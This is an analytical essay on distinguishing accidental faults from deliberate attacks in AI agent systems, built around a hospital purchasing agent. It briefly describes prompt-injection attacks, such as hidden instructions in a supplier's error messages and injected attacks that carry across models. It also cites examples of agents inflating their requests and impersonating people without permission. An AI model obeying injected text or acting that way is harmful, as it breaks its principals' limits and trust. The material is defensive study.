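| Reversible actions, such as orders that staff can cancel for a day | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps less if the attacker hides the action |
| Checksum | Detects accidental changes | Fails if the attacker can recompute it |
| Message authentication code | Detects accidental changes | Detects changes by anyone without the secret key |
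| Automatic retries | Get past brief faults | Can give the attacker more attempts |
| Detailed error messages | Help engineers find the cause | Help the attacker plan |
| Carrying on when a check is unavailable | Keeps the drug arriving | Rewards an attacker who disables the check |

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a file. The hospital's import script could send one with each night's stock records, and the database could recalculate it on arrival. If a dropped connection cuts off part of the file, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But the method is public, so an intruder who edits the file can attach a new checksum. A message authentication code depends on both the file and a secret key, so an intruder without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered file.

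Neither would catch the hospital's duplicated rows, because the script sends the same intact file twice. To catch them, the hospital could number each night's file, include the number in the authentication code, and have the database refuse any file whose number it has already accepted. This would also stop an intruder from resending an old file.

Retries protect against random faults, but they can help an attacker if the agent rereads hostile text each time. If a random fault spoils one call in ten and the agent tries up to four times, all four calls fail in only one case in 10,000. Now suppose a dishonest supplier's server returns an error message containing a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it on 5 per cent of readings. Over four independent readings, the chance that the agent follows it at least once is about 19 per cent. The hospital can avoid most of this extra risk by having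 ordinary code do the retrying and show the language model only the final result. It can also keep detailed error messages in an internal log and send outsiders only a short notice.

### When a check is unavailable

*Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access*, a 2022 advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers who disabled a login check at a non-governmental organisation. They guessed the password of a dormant account and used a known software flaw to become administrators. Logins also required a second step, which the organisation's computers confirmed with an outside server. The attackers edited a file so that these requests never reached the server. By default, the software let users in if the server was unreachable (it would "fail open"), so the attackers could then log in to other accounts with only a password.

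That default makes sense if only faults can cut off the server, since it keeps a network problem from locking out the staff. The hospital faces a similar choice if the service that verifies its suppliers goes down. Stopping all orders could cause a shortage, but allowing all of them would reward anyone who can take the service down. The hospital could instead allow only ordinary quantities from established suppliers until the service is back.

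### Sensors that must agree

Requiring two sources to agree is a common way to reduce false alarms, but it can let an attacker block a real alarm by tampering with just one source. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) tested this requirement on 627 intensive care recordings, each with a heart signal from electrodes and a pulse signal from a light sensor. A simple monitor that used only the heart signal went off in 52 per cent of the cases in which a bedside monitor had falsely reported that the heart had stopped. Requiring both signals to agree reduced this to 4.5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of real cases caught from 88 per cent to 65 per cent.

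They then replaced two seconds of the pulse signal with an older recording. This suppressed 38 per cent of the alarms that the two-signal monitor would have raised for patients in real danger. The monitor that used only the heart signal was unaffected. The exact percentage is uncertain because it comes from only 47 stretches of recording.

The hospital's risk depends on how the agent combines the database count with a shelf count. If the agent orders only when both counts are low, an intruder who controls one of them can prevent an order. If it orders when either count is low, the intruder can cause an unnecessary order. With three sources and a majority vote, an intruder who controls one source cannot decide the result when the other two agree.

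### Why copies of a model share weaknesses

A majority vote helps much less if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose $N$ models make errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$. Averaging their answers reduces the variance as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. If $\rho$ is 0, this equals $N$. If $\rho$ is 1, it equals 1, and the extra models add nothing. For any $\rho$ above 0, it can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many models vote.

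*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B that traded on the answers to two-choice questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent models. Pairs from different model families had a correlation of about 0.40, which would make ten models worth about 2.2. The models were small and the questions covered common misconceptions, which may have made the models' errors more alike.

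Stronger models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one public leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting providers.

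Attacks can also work on more than one model. In the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Between 44 and 81 per cent of these worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a weaker model as a second checker may therefore do little to stop an attacker who can already get past the stronger one.

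### Testing faults and attacks together

*AgentCheck*, released in July 2026, lets developers test how the same agent handles both faults and attacks. It records the tools' responses in a clean run, then replays them with one replaced by, for example, a timeout, an outdated figure or a message containing a hidden instruction. If the agent fails, the developer can add a safeguard and rerun the test with the same fault.

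Its developers tested five agents on 120 tasks each. They also retested the weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with several safeguards. These are the results by type of fault, including those for automatic retries:

| What the tool returned | Passed, all five agents | Passed, Llama alone | Passed, Llama with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error, a timeout or a changed format | 184 of 200 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
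| Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data | 95 of 200 | 14 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| An attack, such as a hidden instruction | 184 of 200 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The agents had more trouble with bad data that showed no obvious sign of error than with attacks, but these attacks did not adapt to the agents. Part of the benefit of retries also comes from the test's design, because the test changes only one response and a second call gets the correct one. In the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues studied, more than 90 per cent of failures were permanent, and retries would not fix those.

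Small differences between safeguards may be due to chance. For example, Llama's score on server errors rose from 5 to 10 out of 10 with a filter for hidden instructions, which should have no effect on such errors. None of the safeguards improved the score for attacks that tried to send the user's data to an outside website. Least privilege might have helped, since an agent without permission to contact unknown websites could not have sent the data.

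### Faults that attackers cause

Some bad inputs come from faults that an attacker caused. The intruders in the CISA case caused a service fault, and attackers can cause hardware faults too. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on a graphics processor of the kind that runs AI models. Flipping a single bit in the weights of each of five image classifiers reduced their accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent.

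They had error correction switched off. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a block of memory and detect two. This is usually enough against random faults, which rarely flip several bits in one block, but an attacker can concentrate the flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports on a stronger attack that the same team and a colleague published in August 2026. With error correction on, the attack caused 387 two-bit errors that the processor detected but could not repair, and two three-bit errors that it "corrected" to the wrong value without warning.

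Within a day, the attacked processor issued a report that it was defective and needed replacement. A technician who followed the report would replace working hardware and leave the attacker's program in place. The researchers recommend treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. A failing memory chip could cause a similar rise, so the advice makes most sense where untrusted programs share the processor.

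### Defences that break without an attacker

The Cloudflare outage disabled a defence by accident, since a bot score of zero for every visitor could not separate people from programs.

A broken check can also cause correct data to be lost. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, describes a case at Facebook in which software checked that a file was not empty before unpacking it. An intermittent fault made the size of some valid files appear to be zero, so the software did not unpack them and their records were missing from the output database.

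An attacker may take advantage of a defence that somebody else's mistake has disabled. If the hospital's supplier check crashes on its own, a fraudster who notices has the same opportunity as one who crashed it deliberately. The hospital should therefore alert its security staff even when it knows the crash was an accident.

### Innocent text and messages from other agents

An agent can obey text that nobody meant as an instruction to it. Suppose a supplier's page includes a notice to its warehouse staff: "Cancel all open orders for batch 12 and start again." The hospital's agent reads this and cancels its order for the drug. The page is accurate and nobody attacked the agent. The Ariane 5 computer made a similar mistake when it used a diagnostic message to steer the rocket.

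A filter trained to recognise attacks might miss the notice, since it contains no threats, disguises or suspicious links. A rule that text from web pages can never trigger a cancellation would work whatever the author intended.

Messages between agents can cause harm even if nothing has broken and no outsider has interfered. Suppose a ward's scheduling agent, whose goal is never to run short of a drug, requests three times what the ward needs, though nobody told it to exaggerate. The purchasing agent treats the request as accurate, and the hospital ends up with more of the drug than it can use before it expires.

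An authentication code could confirm which agent sent such a message and that nobody had altered it, but not that the sender's aims are acceptable. The purchasing agent should therefore apply the same spending limits to requests from other agents as to those from outside.

### Evidence about the cause

Detecting a problem does not identify its cause. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about power grids with many small sources, such as solar panels. If operators mistake an attack for a fault, their repairs may be ineffective and leave the grid vulnerable.

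The hospital could start with a provenance record, which lists who or what wrote each row and when. If a temporary worker's account wrote the second copy of the rows when no import was running, an attack is more likely than a fault. If the import script wrote it just after a dropped connection, a fault is the likely cause, although an intruder could have stolen the script's password or cut the connection deliberately. The hospital should keep the record on a separate system, so that someone who can change the stock figures cannot also change the evidence.

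Authentication codes and digital signatures can help locate where an input went wrong. A signature lets anyone check who approved a message without letting them forge one. An invalid signature means something changed after signing, whether by accident or on purpose. A valid signature on a wrong figure points to a problem before signing or to a stolen key.

Timing can also help tell faults from attacks, since wear tends to develop gradually and an attack may begin abruptly. But it can mislead, as when Cloudflare's engineers wrongly suspected an attack because their network kept failing and recovering. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) notes that an adversary can design an attack to look like a fault.

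Combining different kinds of evidence makes imitation harder. Ahsan and colleagues start with the measurement named in an incident report. They trace where the software got that measurement and which commands it influenced, then look for patterns of events in the logs along that path. They tried this on five cases, including one designed to show how the method could reach the wrong conclusion. These cases show that the approach can work, but not how often it does. *CyPhERS* (2023) combines network traffic with physical measurements. In a test with tanks, pumps and valves, it could identify the type of two attacks in which someone intercepted messages, while the methods it was compared with could at best detect the attacks' physical effects.

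### The chance that an anomaly is an attack

Suppose 2 per cent of the hospital's data anomalies are attacks and the rest are faults. In 60 per cent of the attacks and 5 per cent of the faults, someone or something has changed the table outside the usual import hours. If this symptom appears, the chance of an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.20.$$

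Of 1,000 anomalies, 20 would be attacks and 980 would be faults. The symptom would appear in 12 of the attacks and 49 of the faults, so only 12 of the 61 anomalies with the symptom would be attacks, even though the symptom is 12 times as common in attacks as in faults.

A second symptom with the same rates would raise the chance of an attack to about 75 per cent, provided the two symptoms are independent among attacks and among faults. Attackers can also lower these figures. If they learn to make changes only during import hours, the symptom could become as rare in attacks as in faults, and observing it would leave the chance at 2 per cent.

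### What each mistake costs

The most probable cause is not always the right one to act on. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, assigned a cost to each response to a suspicious sensor reading. Maintenance costs 1 unit if the cause is a fault but 50 if it is an attack, because the attack continues. Calling the security team costs 8 for a fault and 2 for an attack. Asking an analyst to investigate costs 3 for a fault and 6 for an attack, since the analyst may miss it. With these costs, the expected cost of each response to the hospital's anomaly would be:

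| Chance of an attack | Treat it as a fault | Ask an analyst | Treat it as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no symptom checked) | **2.0** | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 20% (one symptom) | 10.8 | **3.6** | 6.8 |
| 75% (two symptoms) | 37.8 | 5.3 | **3.5** |

With one symptom, a fault is still four times as likely as an attack, but treating the anomaly as a fault has the highest expected loss. Asking an analyst has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of an attack is between about 4 and 56 per cent. Aljumaily and colleagues chose the loss values themselves, and other organisations might need very different ones. In a false warning of nuclear attack, for example, treating a fault as an attack could be by far the worse mistake.

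### Tests of automatic diagnosis

Aljumaily and colleagues also trained a program to identify the cause of bad readings in a simulated oilfield with 15 instruments. It checked whether pressures, flows and temperatures fitted together as physics requires. The program detected every attack in the main test, typically within two hours. But when it first raised the alarm, it correctly identified only 42 per cent of attacks, because the early signs resembled faults. Six hours later it identified 73 per cent. For faults, accuracy rose only from 74 to 79 per cent.

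In a test that gave every cause equal weight, acting on the program's first diagnosis led to about twice the loss of treating every alarm as an attack. Waiting six hours and sending unclear cases to an analyst led to the smallest loss, but the calculation left out any harm done during the wait. Deciding at once leads to a smaller loss if an attack does more than about 0.2 to 0.5 units of harm per hour, which is less than 1 per cent of the loss from missing it altogether. The hospital could reduce the harm done during the wait by basing its orders on a shelf count while it investigates.

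Diagnosis can also fail when conditions change. At a second simulated site, with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, the program at first labelled every alarm an attack. It recovered after the researchers adjusted its physical model using normal data from that site. They have not tested it on a real oilfield.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a program to distinguish attacks, sensor faults and medical emergencies in the intensive-care recordings. It was good at recognising attacks, but it labelled 40 per cent of the fault examples as attacks. Of the 92 examples of real emergencies, it recognised only 2 and labelled 71 as attacks. Training it on more examples of emergencies helped only a little. A hospital that ignored alarms whenever such a program suspected an attack would endanger patients.

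The researchers tested both programs on attacks they had designed in advance. In another test, Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the physical model and kept the false readings consistent with it. The program detected 45 per cent of these attacks but attributed only 2 per cent to an attacker. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins likewise found that detectors did no better than chance when an attacker replayed old heart and pulse signals together. They suggest also checking information outside the signals, such as which device sent them, whether their authentication codes are valid, and what else happened on the network.

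## Should safety and security analysis be combined?

The hospital could ask one team to look for both faults and attacks, or give faults to its safety engineers and attacks to its security staff. Two teams would examine the same database, agent and supplier pages and try to prevent the same shortage, but they would need different skills and evidence. Specialists disagree about whether the overlap or the differences matter more.

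### The case for separate analyses

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose dividing the work by intent, so that AI safety deals with unintended harm and AI security deals with deliberate attacks. Safety uses tools such as error-detecting codes and robustness tests, while security uses tools such as cryptography and models of attackers. The paper argues that using the two terms loosely makes it harder to match the tool to the problem. The International AI Safety Report, for example, counts malicious use as a safety risk. A regulator that used "safety" in the same way could require tests under normal conditions and wrongly think that the tests covered attackers.

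The two kinds of analysis also go out of date for different reasons. An FMEA of the hospital's import script stays valid until the script or the systems around it change, but a threat model can become outdated when someone publishes a new attack, even if nothing at the hospital has changed. A yearly review might therefore be enough for the FMEA but not for the threat model.

Auditors have a practical reason to separate safety and security analysis. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe a list of risks that their company developed while assessing more than fifty AI systems. They split a risk in two if testing it would take two different methods, and they merge risks that auditors would always test together. They put attacks under "security and misuse" and unintentional failures under "reliability", because threat modelling and quality assurance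 are different disciplines.

Their grading also suits attacks better than accidents. They grade each risk by its worst result in any test. In their worked example, an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address in none of the trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, in 51 per cent after one example, and in 84 per cent after three. They based the grade on the 84 per cent. An attacker would choose the prompt with three examples, but the risk of an accident depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in ordinary use.

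Splitting risks by test method is sensible for planning an audit, but it can hide how a harm happens. The doubled stock figure could appear under both reliability and security. If an administrator switched off a duplicate check and an intruder then exploited its absence, two auditors working from separate lists might each find half of the problem.

Lin and colleagues want safety and security analysts to pay attention to each other's fields. They point out that an attack can cause an accident, that a safety flaw can give an attacker an opening, and that fixing one problem can create another. They argue for clear definitions and specialised tools, which could be used by either one combined team or two separate ones.

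### The case for a joint analysis

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that an agent's safety and security both depend on how its models, tools and data interact. They give examples of security failures that harm users, as when false information in an agent's memory leads it to make unsafe decisions. A safety failure can also lead to a security failure. In one of their examples, an agent that nobody has attacked negotiates too aggressively with suppliers and ends up breaking a security rule by impersonating a person without permission.

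They therefore assess the risk of the whole system from the risks of its components, including risks that make each other worse. They use "safety" and "security" interchangeably in much of their discussion because security failures and other failures can both harm users.

A joint framework can still neglect either safety or security. Ghosh and colleagues published records of 10,796 runs of a research agent. Only 400 were benign, and the rest were attacks, including those in the half of the data labelled "safety". The records are useful for studying how attacks spread through an agent but provide little evidence about accidental faults.

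Conflicts between safeguards are a better reason to combine the analyses. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti et al., 2021) gives the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Suppose the hospital's security staff require two people to approve any manual change to the stock table. An intruder with one stolen password can no longer falsify the figures. But a clerk who finds duplicate rows at night has to wait for a colleague before deleting them, and the agent may miss an order in the meantime. If the security staff work alone, they could adopt the rule without hearing about this delay.

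### STPA-Sec and STPA-SafeSec

STPA-Sec follows the same four steps as STPA but looks for vulnerabilities instead of hazards. In *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) explain that its users try to control these vulnerabilities instead of reacting to each threat. The paper compares this to strengthening a castle's walls without worrying about who the enemy is.

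This approach works well against a shortage at the hospital. An alarm based on shelf counts could warn of a late order whether a faulty script or an intruder had corrupted the stock figure. The hospital would still need to consider intruders when designing the alarm, since one who can change the stock table may also be able to change the shelf count.

*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, reports problems that arose when they applied the method to the battery management system of a hybrid car. According to Yu and colleagues, the main criticisms were these:

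- STPA-Sec gives analysts little guidance on how someone might deliberately cause an unsafe command.
- It leaves out exchanges of data that are not directly connected to controlling the process.
- It does not adequately cover properties such as confidentiality.

The last two criticisms would matter if a competitor of the hospital's supplier read the hospital's negotiated prices. The agent would still order the right amount at the right time, so an analyst who looked only for unsafe control actions would have no reason to list the leak. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner proposed improvements, including prompts for analysts to consider tampered feedback or a deliberately overloaded feedback path. These improvements help more with the first criticism than with leaks.

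Yu and colleagues replaced the control diagram with a map of data flows. For each function, analysts ask whether harm could result if it does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or runs at the wrong time. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, whatever called it, its computing resources and its connections. At the hospital, the function that compares prices might give a correct answer but send the prices over an unprotected connection, which analysts could record using this method.

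They tried both methods on a system that unlocks a car from a phone and concluded that theirs found more problems with information. But they assumed no random hardware failures and no developer errors. The comparison is some evidence that data flows help analysts find attacks, but it does not test whether the method can handle faults and attacks together.

STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one analysis. It adds security constraints, including some unrelated to safety, and links the abstract control diagram to real equipment. On the hospital's diagram, one arrow shows the stock figure going from the database to the agent. With STPA-SafeSec, the team would also record the server, network connection and MCP tool behind that arrow, and could then ask where the figure might change by accident or on purpose. Kolb and colleagues say that the method can reveal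 conflicts between safety and security, but that experts still have to do the analysis by hand.

### FMEA with attacks added

FMVEA (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) extends FMEA in a similar way. Alongside failure modes, the team lists threat modes, which are ways of exploiting a vulnerability. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, FMVEA uses Microsoft's STRIDE checklist to find them. Part of the hospital's worksheet might look like this:

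| Component | What goes wrong | What makes it possible | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock database | Failure: the total is doubled | The import restarts and copies every row again | The agent orders late |
| Stock database | Tampering: someone doubles the total | A temporary worker's account can edit the table | The agent orders late |
| Supplier page | Spoofing: a fraudster imitates a supplier | The agent does not verify who runs the page | The hospital pays the fraudster |

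The worksheet shows that the first two problems have the same effect, so the team can look for a control that helps with both. Ranking them is harder, because FMEA's occurrence rating has no obvious meaning for an attack.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, ran into this problem with a system that brakes a car before a collision. Their FMEA included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated this attack 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The product of these ratings, called the risk priority number, was only 15, which they described as misleading. The highest in the analysis was 80. Even with an occurrence rating of 5, the attack would have scored 75 and ranked below an ordinary software defect. A team that uses FMVEA could avoid this by listing faults and attacks together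 but ranking them separately.

### An attack-fault tree for the hospital

A fault tree starts with a failure and breaks it down into its possible causes. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s, and attack trees came later as their counterpart in security. An attack-fault tree includes both faults and attacks as possible causes of the same outcome.

Suppose the hospital's import runs at night and the agent checks the stock in the afternoon. The hospital orders 300 units every 15 days. On the morning when an order is due, a pharmacist counts the shelf and compares the result with the database. The tree for a shortage could then look like this:

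- Outcome: the hospital runs out of the drug. This requires both of the following.
  - The reported stock is far too high when an order is due. Any one of these is enough.
    - Fault: the import has copied every row twice.
    - Fault: the import has stopped, and the database still returns an old total.
    - Attack: a temporary worker copies the rows.
    - Attack: an outsider first breaks into the database and then copies the rows.
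  - The shelf count does not reveal the error.

The break-in has to come before the copying, and attack-fault trees have a special gate for steps that must happen in order.

Different numbers belong on the two kinds of branch. A fault can have a probability or a rate, which the hospital can estimate from its logs. An attack can have a cost, a required level of skill, a duration and a chance of success if someone attempts it. These invented figures show how the calculation works:

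| Event | Number | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The import copies every row twice | Affects 2% of orders | Import logs |
| The import stops | Affects 1% of orders | Import logs |
| A temporary worker copies the rows | Succeeds in 30% of attempts, costs €2,000 | Simulated attacks, expert judgement |
| An outsider breaks in and copies the rows | Succeeds in 10% of attempts, costs €20,000 | Simulated attacks, expert judgement |
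| The pharmacist skips the shelf count | Happens for 10% of orders | Pharmacy records |

Kolb and colleagues explain that the two kinds of tree treat alternatives differently. In a fault tree, the chance that at least one of two independent faults occurs is

$$0.02 + 0.01 - 0.02 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03.$$

In an attack tree, the attacker picks the best route, so the result is the larger of the two chances:

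$$\max(0.30,\ 0.10) = 0.30.$$

If the attacker could try both routes independently, the chance would rise to 37 per cent. Analysts can also describe the attacker's resources. An attacker with a budget of €5,000 could use only the temporary worker's route, and one with €1,000 could use neither.

The chance that the shelf count fails to prevent a shortage depends on whether the cause is a fault or an attack. A fault from the night before is already in the database when the pharmacist counts, so it causes a shortage only if the pharmacist skips the count. The chance of such a shortage is 3 per cent times the 10 per cent chance of a skipped count, or 0.3 per cent per order. Over about 24 orders, this is roughly 7 per cent a year. An attacker who knows the routine can copy the rows at midday, after the count and before the agent checks the stock. The count then provides no protection, and the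 attack still succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the hospital used the 10 per cent figure for attacks too, it would calculate a success rate of only 3 per cent.

To get a single probability for the shortage, the hospital would also need $q$, the chance that someone attempts the attack during the year. If there is at most one attempt, and it is independent of the faults, then

$$P(\text{shortage}) = 1 - (1 - 0.07)(1 - 0.30\,q).$$

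Nobody at the hospital can measure $q$, but the tree can still help with a decision. Suppose requiring two people to approve manual changes reduces the attack's chance of success from 30 to 10 per cent, but also raises the yearly chance of an accidental shortage from 7 to 11 per cent by slowing down repairs. The rule makes a shortage less likely overall only if $q$ is above about 21 per cent. The safety engineers and security staff could discuss whether an attempt is that likely, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

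The literature offers limited help with such trade-offs. Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, half of which combine fault trees with attack trees. None introduced new elements to represent how safety and security affect each other, or new measures of that interaction. Most of the examples were small, and the largest attack-fault tree had only 24 gates (the points where branches join), so it is unclear how well these methods would work for a company with hundreds of tools and data sources.

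Attack-fault trees also stop distinguishing faults from attacks once the final outcome occurs. The hospital should report the 7 per cent and the 30 per cent alongside any total, because they require different responses.

### FMEA and STPA applied to the same system

A combined analysis also depends on how many hazards its underlying method finds. Sulaman and colleagues compared an FMEA of the collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The researchers counted 13 as common to both, 8 as found only by FMEA and 9 as found only by STPA.

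Their detailed list gives a slightly different result. Two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. That leaves 11 hazards unique to STPA. Of the 30 different hazards in total, STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. STPA found 11 of the 19 hazards that FMEA found, or 58 per cent. If it found the same share of all hazards, there would be about 38, and both methods would have missed about 8. The true number is probably higher, because obvious hazards are easy to find with either method, which increases the overlap.

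The STPA and the FMEA identified similar types of hazard, though the STPA gave more detailed causes. Only the FMEA listed an attacker. This does not show that FMEA is better at finding attacks, since there was only one such entry and a different person carried out each analysis.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reduces the influence of individual analysts by comparing groups. Twenty-one students used FMEA, STPA or fault trees. Those using STPA scored 12 per cent higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Both differences were statistically significant. Professionals who already know FMEA well might get different results.

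Other comparisons also favour using more than one method. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites a study of ships that recommends using STPA with FMEA, and a study of automatic brakes in which each of four methods had advantages. A hospital that could do only one extra analysis would have to choose between a second safety method and a first security method. If nobody has considered attacks before, the security method would probably find more new risks.

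### Risk assessment with and without probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for identifying which sequences of events could lead to harm and estimating how likely each is and how bad the result would be. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the risk of damage to a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI.

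Engineers cannot simply apply the usual risk calculation to a neural network, because it has no parts with known failure rates. For a power grid, they can combine the known failure rates of generators, lines and transformers to get the risk for the whole grid. Developers may also change a neural network's behaviour with further training, and an advanced system might find ways to fail that nobody had included in a diagram.

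Assessors who use the method start with aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

A band could settle some of the hospital's decisions. If the chance of an attempted attack is between 1 and 10 per cent a year, it is below the 21 per cent threshold, and the hospital should not adopt the two-person rule. A band from 10 to 100 per cent would leave the decision open.

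Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider probabilities impractical for systems built on language models, particularly when attackers adapt. The usual formula for yearly risk is

$$R = \sum_i f_i c_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens per year and $c_i$ is the harm it does each time. To use it, analysts have to list all the events and estimate how often each one happens. Gutfraind and Bier recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields that do not depend on these estimates. The strategies fall into five groups:

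- designing a system to withstand surprises, for example with safety margins and several layers of defence;
- detecting problems early and responding to them;
- using systematic procedures to find risks, which include FMEA and STAMP;
- countering adversaries who adapt, for example with deception or random changes to defences;
- planning in stages, for example by testing a series of prototypes.

Some safeguards help against both faults and attacks, but not equally. Raising the hospital's reorder level to 280 units would protect it against a doubled stock figure, but an intruder who knew this could triple the figure instead. The agent would then order only when about 93 units were left, and the hospital would run out before the delivery arrived.

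There is little evidence about how much the catalogue helps. In an earlier study, reviewers searched it for ways to reduce false statements by one system built on a language model. They judged 15 per cent of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project, and the project had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. The study did not cover attacks. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that probabilities may lead to more cost-effective choices once enough data exist. The hospital could already use probabilities for its import script, while relying on safety margins and layered defences against intruders.

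### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs of the same article. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a loan. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and names threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

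A developer therefore has to address both kinds of input but can choose whether to analyse them together. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without defining how to assess them. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical details. The hospital's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 might not apply to it.

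The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the original timetable, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so older compliance guides may give the wrong dates.

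Carmakers have separate standards for different causes of the same accident. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian:

| Why the car did not brake | Standard |
|---|---|
| The camera's electronics failed | ISO 26262, on functional safety |
| Low sun blinded a camera that was working normally | ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended function |
| An attacker sent false messages through the car's network | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

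ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the approach of the two safety standards to AI in road vehicles. The division gives each group of specialists a clear task, and it accounts for the fact that a system can be dangerous without a fault or an attack. But one accident can have several of these causes, as when an attacker waits for low sun before blocking the car's radar. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* presents a joint analysis of functional safety and cybersecurity. A carmaker that used it would still need someone to examine the effect of low sun.

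## How could either kind of input lead to a catastrophe?

The hospital's wrong stock figure leaves one building without one drug for two days. False information could cause a catastrophe if it reached a huge number of systems at once, or a single system that controls something extremely dangerous, such as nuclear weapons.

### One cause, many systems

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use purchasing agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a doubled stock figure in any month. If these faults are independent, about 10 hospitals run short in a typical month, and they can borrow from the other 990. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same import script, and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that an update makes it copy every row twice. The average is still 10 shortages a month, but most months have none, and about once every eight years all 1,000 hospitals run short at once and have nobody to borrow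 from.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause could also be a model, data source or cloud provider that many systems share. An FMEA of a single hospital could easily miss the difference, because that hospital's chance of a shortage is 1 per cent a month either way.

An attacker could use the same update to reach every hospital. They could also wait for an epidemic, choose a drug that has no substitute, and disable the low-stock alarms on the same day.

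### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers that run its Falcon software, which detects attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the file caused Windows to crash:

1. In February, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20.
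2. The tests, and the first rules that customers received, accepted any value for the 21st input. The software therefore never had to look it up, and the fault stayed dormant.
3. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value for the 21st input. A validation program checked the rule against the definition, which wrongly promised 21 inputs, and passed it.
4. On customers' computers, the software looked for a value that did not exist, read past the end of its list and crashed the whole machine.

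The validation program used the same mistaken definition as the rule, so it was no more independent a check than querying the hospital's stock table again.

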